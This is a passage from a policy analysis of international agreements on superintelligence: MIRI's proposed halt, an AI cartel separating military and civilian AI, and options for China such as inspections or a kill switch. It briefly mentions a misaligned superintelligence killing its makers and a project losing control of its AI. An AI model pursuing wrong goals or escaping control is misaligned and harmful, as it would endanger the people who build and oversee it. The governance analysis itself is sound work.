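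MIRI separately describes how members would deal with countries that refused to join. If those countries changed their minds, they could get technical help and use computing power under supervision. Until then, members would deny them AI chips and chipmaking machines and could ban imports of their AI services. The chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. If they moved towards superintelligence anyway, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to destroying hardware.

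Russia and India might resent rules that two other countries had written, but they would not face a winner with superintelligence, so they would have less reason to take desperate measures than if a consortium were racing ahead. A country that thought it could build superintelligence quickly might still try, and MIRI accepts that members might abandon the agreement and race too if they weren't sure they could stop that country.

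The best argument for the halt is that it would remove what China has most reason to fear from an American project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* adds that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill its makers too. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the truce in which Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But it concedes that the threat from AI is not clear or external in the same way. A government may hope to control a superintelligence, whereas neither side in China's civil war expected victory to give it control of the Japanese army.

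According to Scher and colleagues, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with joint declarations and confidential reports on the most powerful systems, and the talks of 2026 have barely reached that stage. They also accept that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and markets.

Waiting makes the agreement harder to design. The agreement mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments would need more invasive controls once existing models could do much of AI research. AI is doing a growing share of that research, which suggests that this point is close or has already passed.

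### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think arms control for AI itself is hopeless. They say AI is in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and are so closely connected that inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who examines an AI model's algorithms and training data might learn both military and commercial secrets, whereas one in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

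One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members could put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in ways that people can check. Regular audits would check for these features. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to receive military AI from members.

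Policy has previously made technologies easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easier to distinguish.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because it could have lost up to $600 million a year if other countries shut it out of regulated markets. Governments buy a lot of AI and could similarly refuse to buy from companies outside the cartel.

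Joining the cartel would let China help write the rules without opening its whole AI industry to foreigners. It could also make an American military build-up easier to see. But Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel can work only if reaching AGI first gives no country a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. They also assume that private companies will keep leading AI development and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. A secret national project racing to superintelligence would violate all three assumptions.

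The inspections would be difficult even without such a project. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) finds that governments could verify some AI agreements, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A label also shows only how an army has classified a system, and a general model with no military label could still plan an attack. The cartel is therefore better suited to managing ordinary military competition than to reassuring China about an AGI project.

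### How much control would China need?

The designs offer China different kinds of inclusion, which a future agreement could combine. The ratings in this table are rough judgements about an American-led project that is still building AGI.

| What China gets | Effect on its motive to race or attack | Leaked knowledge | Delay to decisions | Power for authoritarian governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
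| Benefits only | Small to moderate | Low | None | Very little |
| Inspection rights | Moderate, but can backfire | High | Small | Little |
| A vote that cannot block | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Some |
| A veto or kill switch | Potentially large | Moderate to high | Possible deadlock | Great power to stop the project |

Sharing benefits with rivals makes losing the race less bad for them, and the game models suggest that this reduces the temptation to rush. Benefits are also the easiest thing for the United States to offer. Technology would leak mainly through China distilling the models it was allowed to use. But a share of the profits would do little to reassure a government that feared domination or an uncontrolled AI, and the project could stop paying at any time.

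Inspectors could reassure China that a pause was real, so that it could slow down too without being tricked. They could also look for signs that the project was losing control of its AI, which would help safety in a way that money cannot. But their reports could strengthen the case for an attack if they showed that Beijing had underestimated the project.

The inspectors would also learn how to build the technology. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its "Plan A" includes a great deal of openness, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the LessWrong discussion of the scenario, a reader considered a stricter alternative in which each country's officials are constantly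 present in the other's laboratories. The reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient new algorithm, and that each could use it in secret. A halt reduces this problem because there is less new research to leak.

A vote on the project's board gives China early warning of the project's plans and regular chances to object. Some governments value that, and it would make the project more legitimate. But if the United States can always outvote China, the vote does little to protect China after AGI, while every board meeting gives China information about the project.

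A kill switch could still work if the Americans broke the rules and ignored China's veto over decisions it considered dangerous. In the earlier worked example, an attack made sense only if Chinese leaders thought that the American project had at least a 14% chance of transforming the balance of power. If China had a switch that worked 90% of the time and restored the old balance, even a project otherwise certain to transform it would have only a 10% chance of doing so. China would then have no reason to attack, even if attacking did it no harm. That example assumed very generous American concessions, and without them, sabotage that did China little harm might still be worthwhile. The switch also wouldn't stop a copy of the model running in a secret data centre, so China would need inspectors as well.

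Giving more governments a shutdown switch raises the chance that one of them will use it by mistake or as blackmail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine founders has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one shutdown is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Adding China, with a 10% chance, raises it to 25%. Some shutdowns would improve safety by stopping a dangerous AI, but others would only help a rival project catch up. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a symmetrical version called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which would also put China's computing power at risk.

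The objection about authoritarian power is weaker against a switch than against a veto over the AI's values. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the AI should help protect individual rights and should not be loyal to any single country or person. With a veto over these values, China could demand weaker protection for rights in exchange for its consent. A switch would let China stop an AI that served only the United States, but not choose what the AI did instead. China could still threaten to use the switch unless it got its way, so the agreement would need to limit when China could use it.

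An agreement could give China inspection rights and a kill switch without giving it a vote on the AI's values. This would address China's fear of domination more directly than a minority shareholding. But MacAskill doubts that the United States would let even its closest allies shut down American data centres.
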